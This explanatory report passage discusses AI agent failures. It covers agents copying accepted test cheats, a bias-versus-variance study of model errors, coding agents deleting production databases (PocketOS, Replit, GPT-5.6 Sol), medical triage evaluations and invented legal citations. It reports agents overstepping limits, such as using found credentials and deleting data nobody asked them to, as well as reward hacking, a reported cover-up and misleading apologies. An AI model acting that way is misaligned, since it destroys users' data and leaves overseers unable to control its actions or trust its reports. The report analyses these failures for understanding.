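- When a note stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. The remaining agents had a working method but no longer had approval for it.
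- An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still cheated.

Catching the cheat therefore wasn't enough to stop other agents from copying it while they could still read it. Warnings from honest agents helped much more if they came before the cheat had been accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% for an accepted one.

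The habit also carried over to new problems in the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, even though its record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so clearing the conversation removed most of the effect.

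Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Copying may not explain all of that difference, because in a separate experiment agents also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task.

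The experiments offered no honest way to pass the faulty test, which probably makes cheating more tempting than it is in most real work. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments. Still, something similar has happened without a planted cheat. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The platform automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents found the trick, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

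How strong this effect is in real incidents remains uncertain. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* considers a case in which OpenAI agents shared exploits on a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have influenced agents that were unusually easy to persuade.

### Do models fail systematically or at random?

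An agent that exploits the same loophole every time fails systematically. An agent whose answer changes with the server load fails at random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, measured how much each kind of failure contributes to a model's errors, using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result lies from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the formula becomes

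1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

Incoherence is the share of an agent's error that comes from variance. An agent that always fails the same 30 tasks out of 100 has no variance, so its incoherence is zero. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21, so its incoherence is 70%.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on questions about science, general knowledge, coding and safety, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were substantially more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

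This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes incoherence, because an unsure model may both reason for longer and give more varied answers. Allowing models to reason more slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that long reasoning is at least partly a symptom of uncertainty.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors became less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed the same or rose, and that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to follow it consistently over many steps.

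Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion calls for caution because the models date from 2025, and the largest Qwen3 model in the size comparison has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models of the time.

The measure can also mislead because it is a ratio. If an agent's chance of success on every task improves from 50% to 90%, its incoherence rises from 50% to 90%. But its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09, so it has become much more dependable.

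Results can also vary when an agent's aim is consistent. An agent determined to make a failing test disappear might delete it on one run and rewrite it on another, which could be counted as incoherence under a measure based on outcomes. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that detecting hidden goals requires further work.

The distinction between bias and variance still matters for choosing a remedy. In an experiment with o4-mini, averaging several answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten cut it to about a tenth, but bias didn't change. Averaging is also impractical for many agents, because actions such as deleting a file can't be repeated and averaged.

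The study's largest gap is reward hacking. Hägele and colleagues believe the scoring in their tasks matched what people wanted, and they expect systematic errors to dominate where it doesn't. Vaid's faulty tests are one such mismatch. When agents could see a cheat that the tests would accept, 94% of them failed in the same way, so a majority vote would have chosen the cheat.

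## What happens when a coding agent fails on a live system?

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS got its data back three days later, but in the meantime customers arrived to collect cars and rental firms had no record of who they were.

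The case is unusually well documented. The customer's founder published an account the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and the hosting company, Railway, replied on its blog (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The accounts match on the command the agent sent but differ on some other points.

### From a test task to a deleted database

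Software companies usually keep their live system, called production, separate from a test copy, called staging, where developers can try changes without affecting customers. The agent at PocketOS, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging.

There it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning roughly that its login details were not the ones the system expected. It could have asked Crane about this, but it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of storage on Railway's servers), which nobody had asked it to do.

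Railway accepts such a command only with an API token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. He writes that he did not know it could also delete production storage.

The agent then sent Railway a single command to delete the volume. According to *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), which includes an interview with Crane, the volume had the same name in staging and production. The agent assumed that the deletion would affect only staging, but the volume held the production database. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation.

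The deletion also erased the backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume. The newest other backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping his customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's command had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Crane wrote his post before he knew this, so it reads as if the loss were permanent.

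### Which mistakes were the agent's?

| Stage | The agent's mistake | What people and services had left exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credential mismatch | Deleted storage instead of asking | Written rules were the main barrier to destructive actions |
| Token | Used a credential meant for another purpose | PocketOS kept the token in a file, and the token gave access to the whole account |
| Deletion | Did not check which environment the volume served | The volume had the same name in both environments, and Railway's API deleted it at once |
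| Backups | Did not check what else the deletion would erase | Railway kept the backups on the same volume, and PocketOS had no other recent copy |

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that they could not, so each one gave full control. Abdelwahab replies that customers could restrict a token to one project, or even one environment, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. A token restricted to staging would have saved the database. But Crane needed this token to manage domains, presumably for the live service, and the token types Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, not whether it can delete things, so a narrower token might still have been able to delete the production volume.

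Railway's responsibility for the instant deletion is clearer. Someone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but the older route that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route. If it had done so before April, Crane could have undone the deletion as soon as he noticed it.

The written rules failed too, though perhaps not quite as Crane describes. He argues that Cursor's built-in instructions and his own project's rules should both have stopped the agent. The rule that the agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive commands in git, the system that tracks versions of code, but deleting a storage volume is not a git command. A sensible employee would see that the rule's purpose covers the deletion, but an agent could miss this because of the wording.

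Crane also accuses Cursor of advertising protections that don't work. He cites a December 2025 case in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team admitted to a critical bug. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic on the PocketOS deletion by the time the data came back, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Anthropic had not yet answered a request for comment. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from Crane and Railway, who both have something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Railway's reply also promotes its tools for agents.

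The loss needed several of these failures at once, so it makes little sense to divide the blame into percentages. Still, the agent made the other failures more dangerous. Programmers had used Railway's API for years to run scripts, which do only what they are written to do. A script would never have searched the disk for a token, so a forgotten token in an unrelated file was a much smaller risk before PocketOS gave an agent access to its files.

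### Other losses, and who vouches for them

The best-known earlier case dates from July 2025, when a startup founder reported that a coding assistant from the company Replit had deleted his firm's production database and then tried to cover it up (Gil, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*). It happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, according to Madden (2026) in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. A code freeze plainly rules out deleting the database, whereas the rule that PocketOS's agent broke was about a different kind of command.

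*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which a developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal website and let it repair problems on its own. The agent used Prisma, a database tool, to compare two versions of the database's structure. Prisma does this with a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt. The agent entered the live database's address in the field for the shadow database, and Prisma wiped all 22 tables, including the site's users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools.

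The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Two tables had disappeared completely because the old files Prisma used to rebuild the structure didn't include them.

In this incident the agent deleted data as a side effect of making a comparison, whereas the PocketOS agent meant to delete something and chose the wrong target. A rule against deleting data might not have helped here, because the agent may not have recognised that the command would delete any.

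Madden, who works at Prisma, argues that the tools are at fault for such losses, not the agents. That is persuasive here, since a person who pasted the address into the wrong field would also have lost the database. It is less so for PocketOS, where the agent had to search for a credential before Railway's weaknesses mattered. Madden was also promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database.

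All published accounts of the Opus 5 case appear to come from the developer's own Reddit post. The same appears to be true of a September 2026 incident in which Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reportedly deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* notes that the developer has since deleted that second post. Both stories are plausible, but outsiders have little evidence to check them against.

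The cause of a failure can be uncertain even when nobody disputes the loss, as in a Swedish case from October. The edited second season of the reality show *The Challenge* disappeared from a production company's server weeks before its premiere, and the broadcaster, TV4, postponed it to 2027. The newspaper Aftonbladet cited unnamed sources who blamed an AI agent with access to the server. Other outlets picked up the story, including Tom's Hardware under the headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. But Gil reports that TV4's investigation attributed the loss to "the human factor" and "not AI".

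The case doesn't belong in a count of confirmed AI failures, though TV4 may have its own reasons to blame human error, and that error could include giving an agent too much access. TV4's programme director also said the big problem was a backup that hadn't worked. The raw footage survived, so the editors could start again.

The evidence is stronger for a group of deletions by GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, because OpenAI, which developed the model, confirmed them. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI startup, wrote that the model had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, had asked it for a small set of test data. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) reports that the model produced the data and ran its tests, then began a clean-up that nobody had requested and deleted his production database. Lemos had made a backup by hand an hour earlier.

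Jucan (2026) reports in *OpenAI admite că noul său model mai șterge din greșeală fișierele utilizatorilor* that OpenAI acknowledged its new model had deleted users' files without authorisation, but described the deletions as rare, good-faith mistakes. OpenAI's investigation found that they usually happened only when several conditions were met at once, including that the user had given Codex, its coding agent, full access to the computer.

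### How skill makes a misunderstanding worse

The PocketOS agent did most of its work correctly. It found a valid token, figured out how to use it with Railway's API, and wrote a working command. A weaker agent would probably have got stuck at the credential mismatch and left the database alone. The agent's decisive mistake was a false belief about which environment the volume served, and its technical skill let it act on that belief.

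OpenAI had seen the same pattern before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. *大模型安全拉响警报* (李, 2026) describes two examples from the model's system card, a report on its behaviour in testing. In the first, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers on a server) named 1, 2 and 3. The model couldn't find them where it looked, so it deleted 5, 6 and 7 instead, and reported only afterwards that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone. In the second, the model couldn't read some files in cloud storage, so it searched the computer, found login credentials in a hidden cache and used them without permission.

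The second example closely resembles what happened at PocketOS, although the model came from a different company. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to models being too eager to finish the task and tending to treat any action as permitted unless the user has clearly forbidden it. If that is right, the PocketOS rule about git commands was the wrong kind of rule, because it prohibited only a few actions and the agent could treat all others as permitted.

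Madden explains that when a safety check blocks an automated command, the error message often names the setting that switches the check off, for example by advising the user to add "--force". A person may read that as a warning, but an agent trying to make the command succeed may follow the advice. In one case Madden cites, a request to change a single field ended with 87 deleted tables because the project's settings pointed to the production database.

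The same persistence accounts for much of agents' usefulness. Most obstacles in programming are harmless, such as a missing file or an outdated package, and an agent that stopped to ask about each one would finish very little. Benchmarks also encourage persistence, because they usually run on disposable systems where an agent that deletes the wrong thing loses at most the credit for one task. On a live system, the same deletion can stop a company's customers from working. Unlike reward hacking, this behaviour can come from an honest attempt to do what the user wanted.

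Speed also matters, mainly because agents shorten the time leading up to a deletion, not the deletion itself. A person would have needed several minutes to find the token and look up how to delete a volume, and could have reconsidered at several points. Crane was watching his screen while the agent worked, and he told Aquino that he realised something was wrong when he began to get texts about systems going down.

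It is less clear that more capable agents cause such losses more often. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended. Lemos wrote that no other model had ever deleted his database, and the developer in the Opus 5 case wrote much the same about weaker models. But people may give better models more access and more ambitious work, which would increase losses even if the models were equally careful. The Princeton study, by contrast, found that newer agents broke far fewer rules in customer service. More capable agents can clearly destroy more through a single misunderstanding, but the effect of capability on how often they misunderstand probably varies from model to model.

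### Are the agents' apologies evidence?

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed instead of checking, taken a destructive action without being asked, and failed to read Railway's documentation. "I violated every principle I was given", it wrote. Crane presents this as a confession, with the agent "on the record".

Parts of the agent's apology are easy to check. Railway has confirmed the command, Crane had access to his project's rules, and a full log would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. The apology adds no evidence for these facts beyond what is in the log.

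The agent's own explanation of why it acted as it did is much weaker evidence. A language model writes it afterwards as a likely continuation of the conversation, and when an upset user demands to know what went wrong, a likely continuation is to accept the blame. Live Science points out that agents tend to say what will appease the user. Gizmodo doubts that anyone should expect a chatbot to assign blame accurately just after it has contributed to a major mistake.

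In the passage of the PocketOS reply that Crane quotes, the agent accepts all the blame and never mentions that the token had far too much power or that Railway deleted volumes without a delay. Anyone who relied on the reply to prevent the next loss would try to make the agent more careful and leave both weaknesses in place.

Other agents have given explanations that sound human but identify no cause. One mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup, wiped it and apologised for a "typo" (Tom's Hardware, *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*). Another, asked to renumber pages, deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes, and blamed its own "carelessness" (Tom's Hardware, *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). A model doesn't use a keyboard, so it can't have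 hit the wrong key, and an engineer can't work out from "carelessness" what to change.

An agent's admission can still be a valuable warning if it comes quickly. In the Opus 5 case, the agent stopped working, said it needed to check for damage, and then told the developer that the database was gone. The developer could check the database at once to verify this, and an early warning gives people more time to save what is left. But users can't count on getting one. The startup founder whose database Replit's assistant deleted reported a cover-up, and OpenAI's system card warns that GPT-5.6 Sol could be deceptive when it reported its results.

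To find the cause, engineers could recreate the situation with a disposable database and run the agent many times, changing one detail at a time. Suppose it deleted the volume in 30 of 100 runs when staging and production used the same name, but in only two of 100 when the names differed. That would be good evidence that the shared name mattered, whatever the agent wrote afterwards.

### How common are such losses?

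Nobody has published a reliable rate of destructive failures by coding agents on live systems. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how many of these failures occurred and how many times an agent could have caused one. Public collections of incident reports give a poor estimate of the number of failures and no estimate of the number of opportunities.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, lists the Opus 5 case as number 1,676 (AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026)). The catalogue also includes car crashes and copyright disputes, so this number is not a count of deleted databases. The database groups cases with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one reported, so one entry may cover several events.

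The number of reports under an entry is no better a measure. The Opus 5 entry has three, but one is the developer's Reddit post and the other two are web articles that retell the incident. One of the articles dates it to early August, although Antipov wrote about it on 30 July. The PocketOS entry in the AI Incident Database collects articles from several technology outlets, which reflects how much attention the story received rather than how many databases the agent deleted.

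Incident collections can also preserve early accounts that are now out of date. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". The 30-hour figure probably comes from Crane's post, where it is how much time had passed when he wrote it. The summary doesn't reflect the later recovery.

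Some entries in the count may be exaggerated, invented or, like the Swedish television case, wrongly attributed to AI. The count also misses many real losses because they never reach a journalist. Companies have little reason to publicise them, and some users mention them only when they ask for help. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum that drew no replies, johanstivenrengifo reported that Railway's own agent, asked to analyse a connection error, had deleted the database and its disk and set up an empty replacement. This seems to conflict with Abdelwahab's assurance that the agent submits all destructive operations for the user's review, although the deletion may have happened before Railway introduced that safeguard.

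It matters even more that we don't know how many sessions these losses came from. If 100 genuine losses came from ten million sessions in which an agent could have deleted something valuable, the rate would be one in 100,000, and a company running 1,000 such sessions a day would expect a loss about every three months. If they came from 100,000 such sessions, the rate would be one in 1,000, and the same company would expect a loss every day. A growing number of news stories could reflect a rising rate or just rising use. There is also no comparable figure for how often people delete production databases by mistake.

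Ordinary samples are too small to settle the question. Zhang's study of misreporting covered 8,600 real coding sessions, which is large for the field. If a sample of that size contained no destructive deletions, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 2,900 sessions. The companies that run agents and host databases have far more data, but OpenAI describes its deletions as rare, which could fit either of the rates above.

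Vendors also publish collections of these failures, which call for more care because the vendor often sells the remedy. Docker, whose software isolates programs from the rest of a computer, publishes "horror stories" about coding agents. In one, Claude was supposed to delete some project folders but added "~/", which stands for the user's home directory, to the end of the command. The command also erased years of documents and family photos. Madden's examples all involve databases, which Prisma's tools manage.

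These articles are often useful for understanding how a failure happened. Docker's explanation of the command is easy to verify, and Madden admits that older versions of Prisma recommended wiping the database when they ran into trouble, which a company is unlikely to have invented about its own product. The articles are much less useful for judging how common such failures are. Madden writes that most data loss caused by agents traces back to a few database commands, but gives no count. The losses at PocketOS, on Shumer's Mac and in the 48,000-file project had other causes.

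## What happens when the gap reaches medicine and law?

Language models get near-perfect scores on medical licensing examinations. But when members of the public used three of them to decide what to do about a set of symptoms, they did no better than people who mostly searched the web. In law, models that can write a convincing argument have also cited cases that don't exist. By October 2026, one database listed more than 2,000 court cases involving such material.

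A patient who wrongly stays at home may not discover the mistake until the illness gets worse, and can't get the lost time back, whereas a company that loses a database usually finds out quickly and may have a backup. Many people are exposed to this risk. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports OpenAI's figure that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT for health information every day.

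### Can the public use what a model knows?

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes an Oxford-led randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including gallstones, pneumonia and a common cold, and agreed on the best of five courses of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

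Participants played the patient in up to two scenarios. They chose one of the five options and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) as often as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

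The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who used the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

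On average, a model mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of its conversations with participants, 26 percentage points less often than when it received the full scenario. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition less often still, by at least another 34 points. So accuracy fell more when people interpreted the advice than when they described the symptoms.

Part of the difference may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included one matching condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. But they also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were only slightly better, at 39%.

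Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's replies could be. The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling a partial American phone number and Australia's emergency number in the same conversation.

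In the most alarming example, two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign, though the study presents the different answers as inconsistency. A doctor would have asked the first person whether their headache came on suddenly too.

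The participants weren't ill, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would, though this also applies to the control group. The age of the models is a bigger limitation. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has since corrected some of the problems. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether the people using them will also do better.

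### Does ChatGPT Health recognise an emergency?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient needs care. They published the study in *Nature Medicine* as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

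The researchers wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as blood tests. They ran each of the 60 versions in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, whether there was an obstacle to care such as poor insurance, and whether there was a misleading remark such as a friend saying the symptoms were nothing serious. For each of the 960 prompts, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

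In clear emergencies, it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 answers, or 52%. It also recommended a doctor's visit for 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home, but never an emergency department visit.

The 52% comes from only two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in five of 32. All five ketoacidosis errors occurred in the version with laboratory results, apparently because ChatGPT Health treated some of the numbers as a sign that the condition was mild. Without those results, it recommended the emergency department every time. It also did not under-triage in any of 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies.

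The misleading remarks affected borderline cases, where the doctors accepted either of two levels. With the remarks, the share of answers that changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, but 30 of the 32 changed answers stayed within the range the doctors accepted. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, although the sample was too small to rule out an important one.

The results for suicidal patients are harder to excuse. In one case, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis line banner in all 16 variants that gave only the symptoms, and in none of the 16 that also included normal blood tests. Across seven such cases, the banner appeared in only four of 14 versions, two per case. In the pills case, the system was consistent within each set of 16 variants, but it was not robust, because adding irrelevant test results switched off a safety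 feature.

OpenAI disputed the study's relevance. In Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower calls the design "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company argues that people use ChatGPT Health in conversations where they can answer follow-up questions. OpenAI also said the product was still available to only a limited number of users. Ramaswamy and colleagues had anticipated the objection about real-world use, and argue that real patients, who give less complete information, would probably get worse advice.

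### How much depends on the form of the answer?

The prompts in the triage test required models to choose one letter and forbade clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated how much this mattered in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They gave the basic variant of all 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, first with the original prompt and then in other formats.

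On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with a single letter, the rate was 21%.

In the free answers, the models advised patients in every under-triaged case to see a doctor soon, usually the same day, and often attached conditions to that advice. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, they told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The scoring put this advice in the 24-to-48-hour category. A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers considered it safe.

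Limiting models to one-letter answers doesn't always make them look better, however. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free-form answers and in none of its 25 one-letter answers. Two Claude models answered correctly every time in both formats.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also report that their reviewing doctor did not think the asthma case clearly required the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues had three doctors set the standard from published guidelines, and they write that no experienced clinician would delay care for such a patient. One doctor's view is not enough to settle the disagreement, but if the reviewing doctor is right, most of the 52% disappears, leaving the 16% error rate on ketoacidosis.

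The re-run did not include ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in the researchers' region, but it does show that 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies. It does not show whether patients would follow a plan with several conditions. Since Bean and colleagues found that people lost about half of the correct suggestions they received, a plain instruction to go to hospital might be safer than a paragraph of careful advice. To find out, researchers would have to let the model ask its questions and then watch what people do.

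### How do newer models perform?

In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested three chatbots in July 2026 with 150 patients' questions about breathing problems. A third of the questions described emergencies. The researchers asked each question twice, about ten days apart, and lung specialists marked the answers without knowing which model had written them.

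| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinically acceptable answers | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Answers with a major safety error | 3.3% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| Emergencies under-triaged | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Questions with consistent answers on both attempts | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

The third row amounts to four, eight and 11 errors on 50 emergency questions, so the difference between ChatGPT and Gemini could easily be due to chance. The last row means ChatGPT's advice differed in a clinically relevant way on nine of the 150 questions. Most patients would ask only once, so they would never see the other answer.

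Other tests have gone better. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three chatbots identified every urgent case among patients receiving cancer treatment and made mistakes only on less urgent ones. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* found that six models chose the right level of care 89% of the time and generally recognised emergencies well.

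A model can catch every emergency by being too cautious. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), Mistral Large missed none of 28 emergencies but chose the right level of urgency in only 43.8% of all cases, because it tended to recommend more urgent care than the patient needed. Overestimating urgency may be the better mistake for one patient, but at 40 million users a day it could fill emergency departments with people who don't need emergency care.

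AI models have probably become better at emergency triage since 2024, and better models have come out since these tests. But the tests all used written cases or questions rather than real patients, who might forget to mention a symptom or ignore the reply.

### Trials in which AI helped

GPT-4o, one of the models that failed to help the British public, was also tested in one of the largest trials of AI in ordinary medical care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 10,000 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya run by the company Penda Health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without AI Consult, a tool that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes.

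Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high in the AI group, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The model cost about four US cents per patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in a baby's heart and credits the tool with keeping her from sending the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

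The trial did not show that patients recovered more often with AI. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Most patients in primary care get better anyway, which makes a benefit hard to detect. The researchers estimate that a study of rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000 patients.

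An earlier study at the same company, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. It too measured the quality of care rather than patients' health, but fewer treatment errors probably do patients at least some good.

The tool also gave bad advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 visits to Penda clinics in 2024. The tool made a harmful recommendation in 115 of them, and in 67 of those visits the recommendation ended up in the final notes. In 118 visits, it led the clinician to remove a risk completely. On those numbers, it did more good than harm if the risks were about equally serious. In the later trial, experts rated 42 of 1,000 serious warnings as unsafe or inappropriate, but they considered the clinician's response to the warning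 unjustified in 716 cases.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 2,069 patients and carers at two hospitals in western China. The chatbot interviewed patients directly before they saw a specialist, then wrote a report for the doctor. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for those who used the chatbot alone and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't, a 29% reduction, and patients found it easier to communicate with the doctor.

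The interview took about three and a half minutes, so the chatbot saved the doctor's time but not the patient's. Specialists rated the reports much higher than the usual ones, but the usual ones contained only the patient's age and sex. The trial's main outcomes were time and people's ratings, which don't measure whether patients received better treatment.

Both trials avoided problems that the British participants had. The Chinese chatbot was designed to take a medical history, so patients didn't have to know which symptoms mattered. In Kenya, a trained clinician examined the patient and decided what to do with the advice. Neither trial used a more capable model than GPT-4o, which suggests that the way people use a model can matter as much as how capable it is.

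### How invented citations reach courts

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, usually with the names of the parties and the volume and page where the decision appears. A language model can write such a citation for a case that never existed, for the same reasons it guesses birthdays. The format will be correct and the summary of the case will probably fit the argument, so a lawyer who only reads through the draft may notice nothing wrong. The mistake reaches the court if the lawyer signs and files the document without looking up each case.

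AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that a judge fined a lawyer $1,000 for filing an AI-assisted motion that contained errors, and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice. The judge wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse", but still granted part of the motion.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of cases involving AI hallucinations in legal filings. NPR (2025) reported 206 cases in July 2025. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) gives 1,545 for early June 2026, and the software vendor Vaquill gives 2,184 for 10 October, including 1,492 in the United States. The database grew by about four cases a day between the first two counts and about five a day between the last two.

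As with deleted databases, the count may be growing only because AI use is growing. Judges may also be checking more carefully, and Charlotin may be finding older decisions. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, generally covers only decisions where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed or that a court never addressed.

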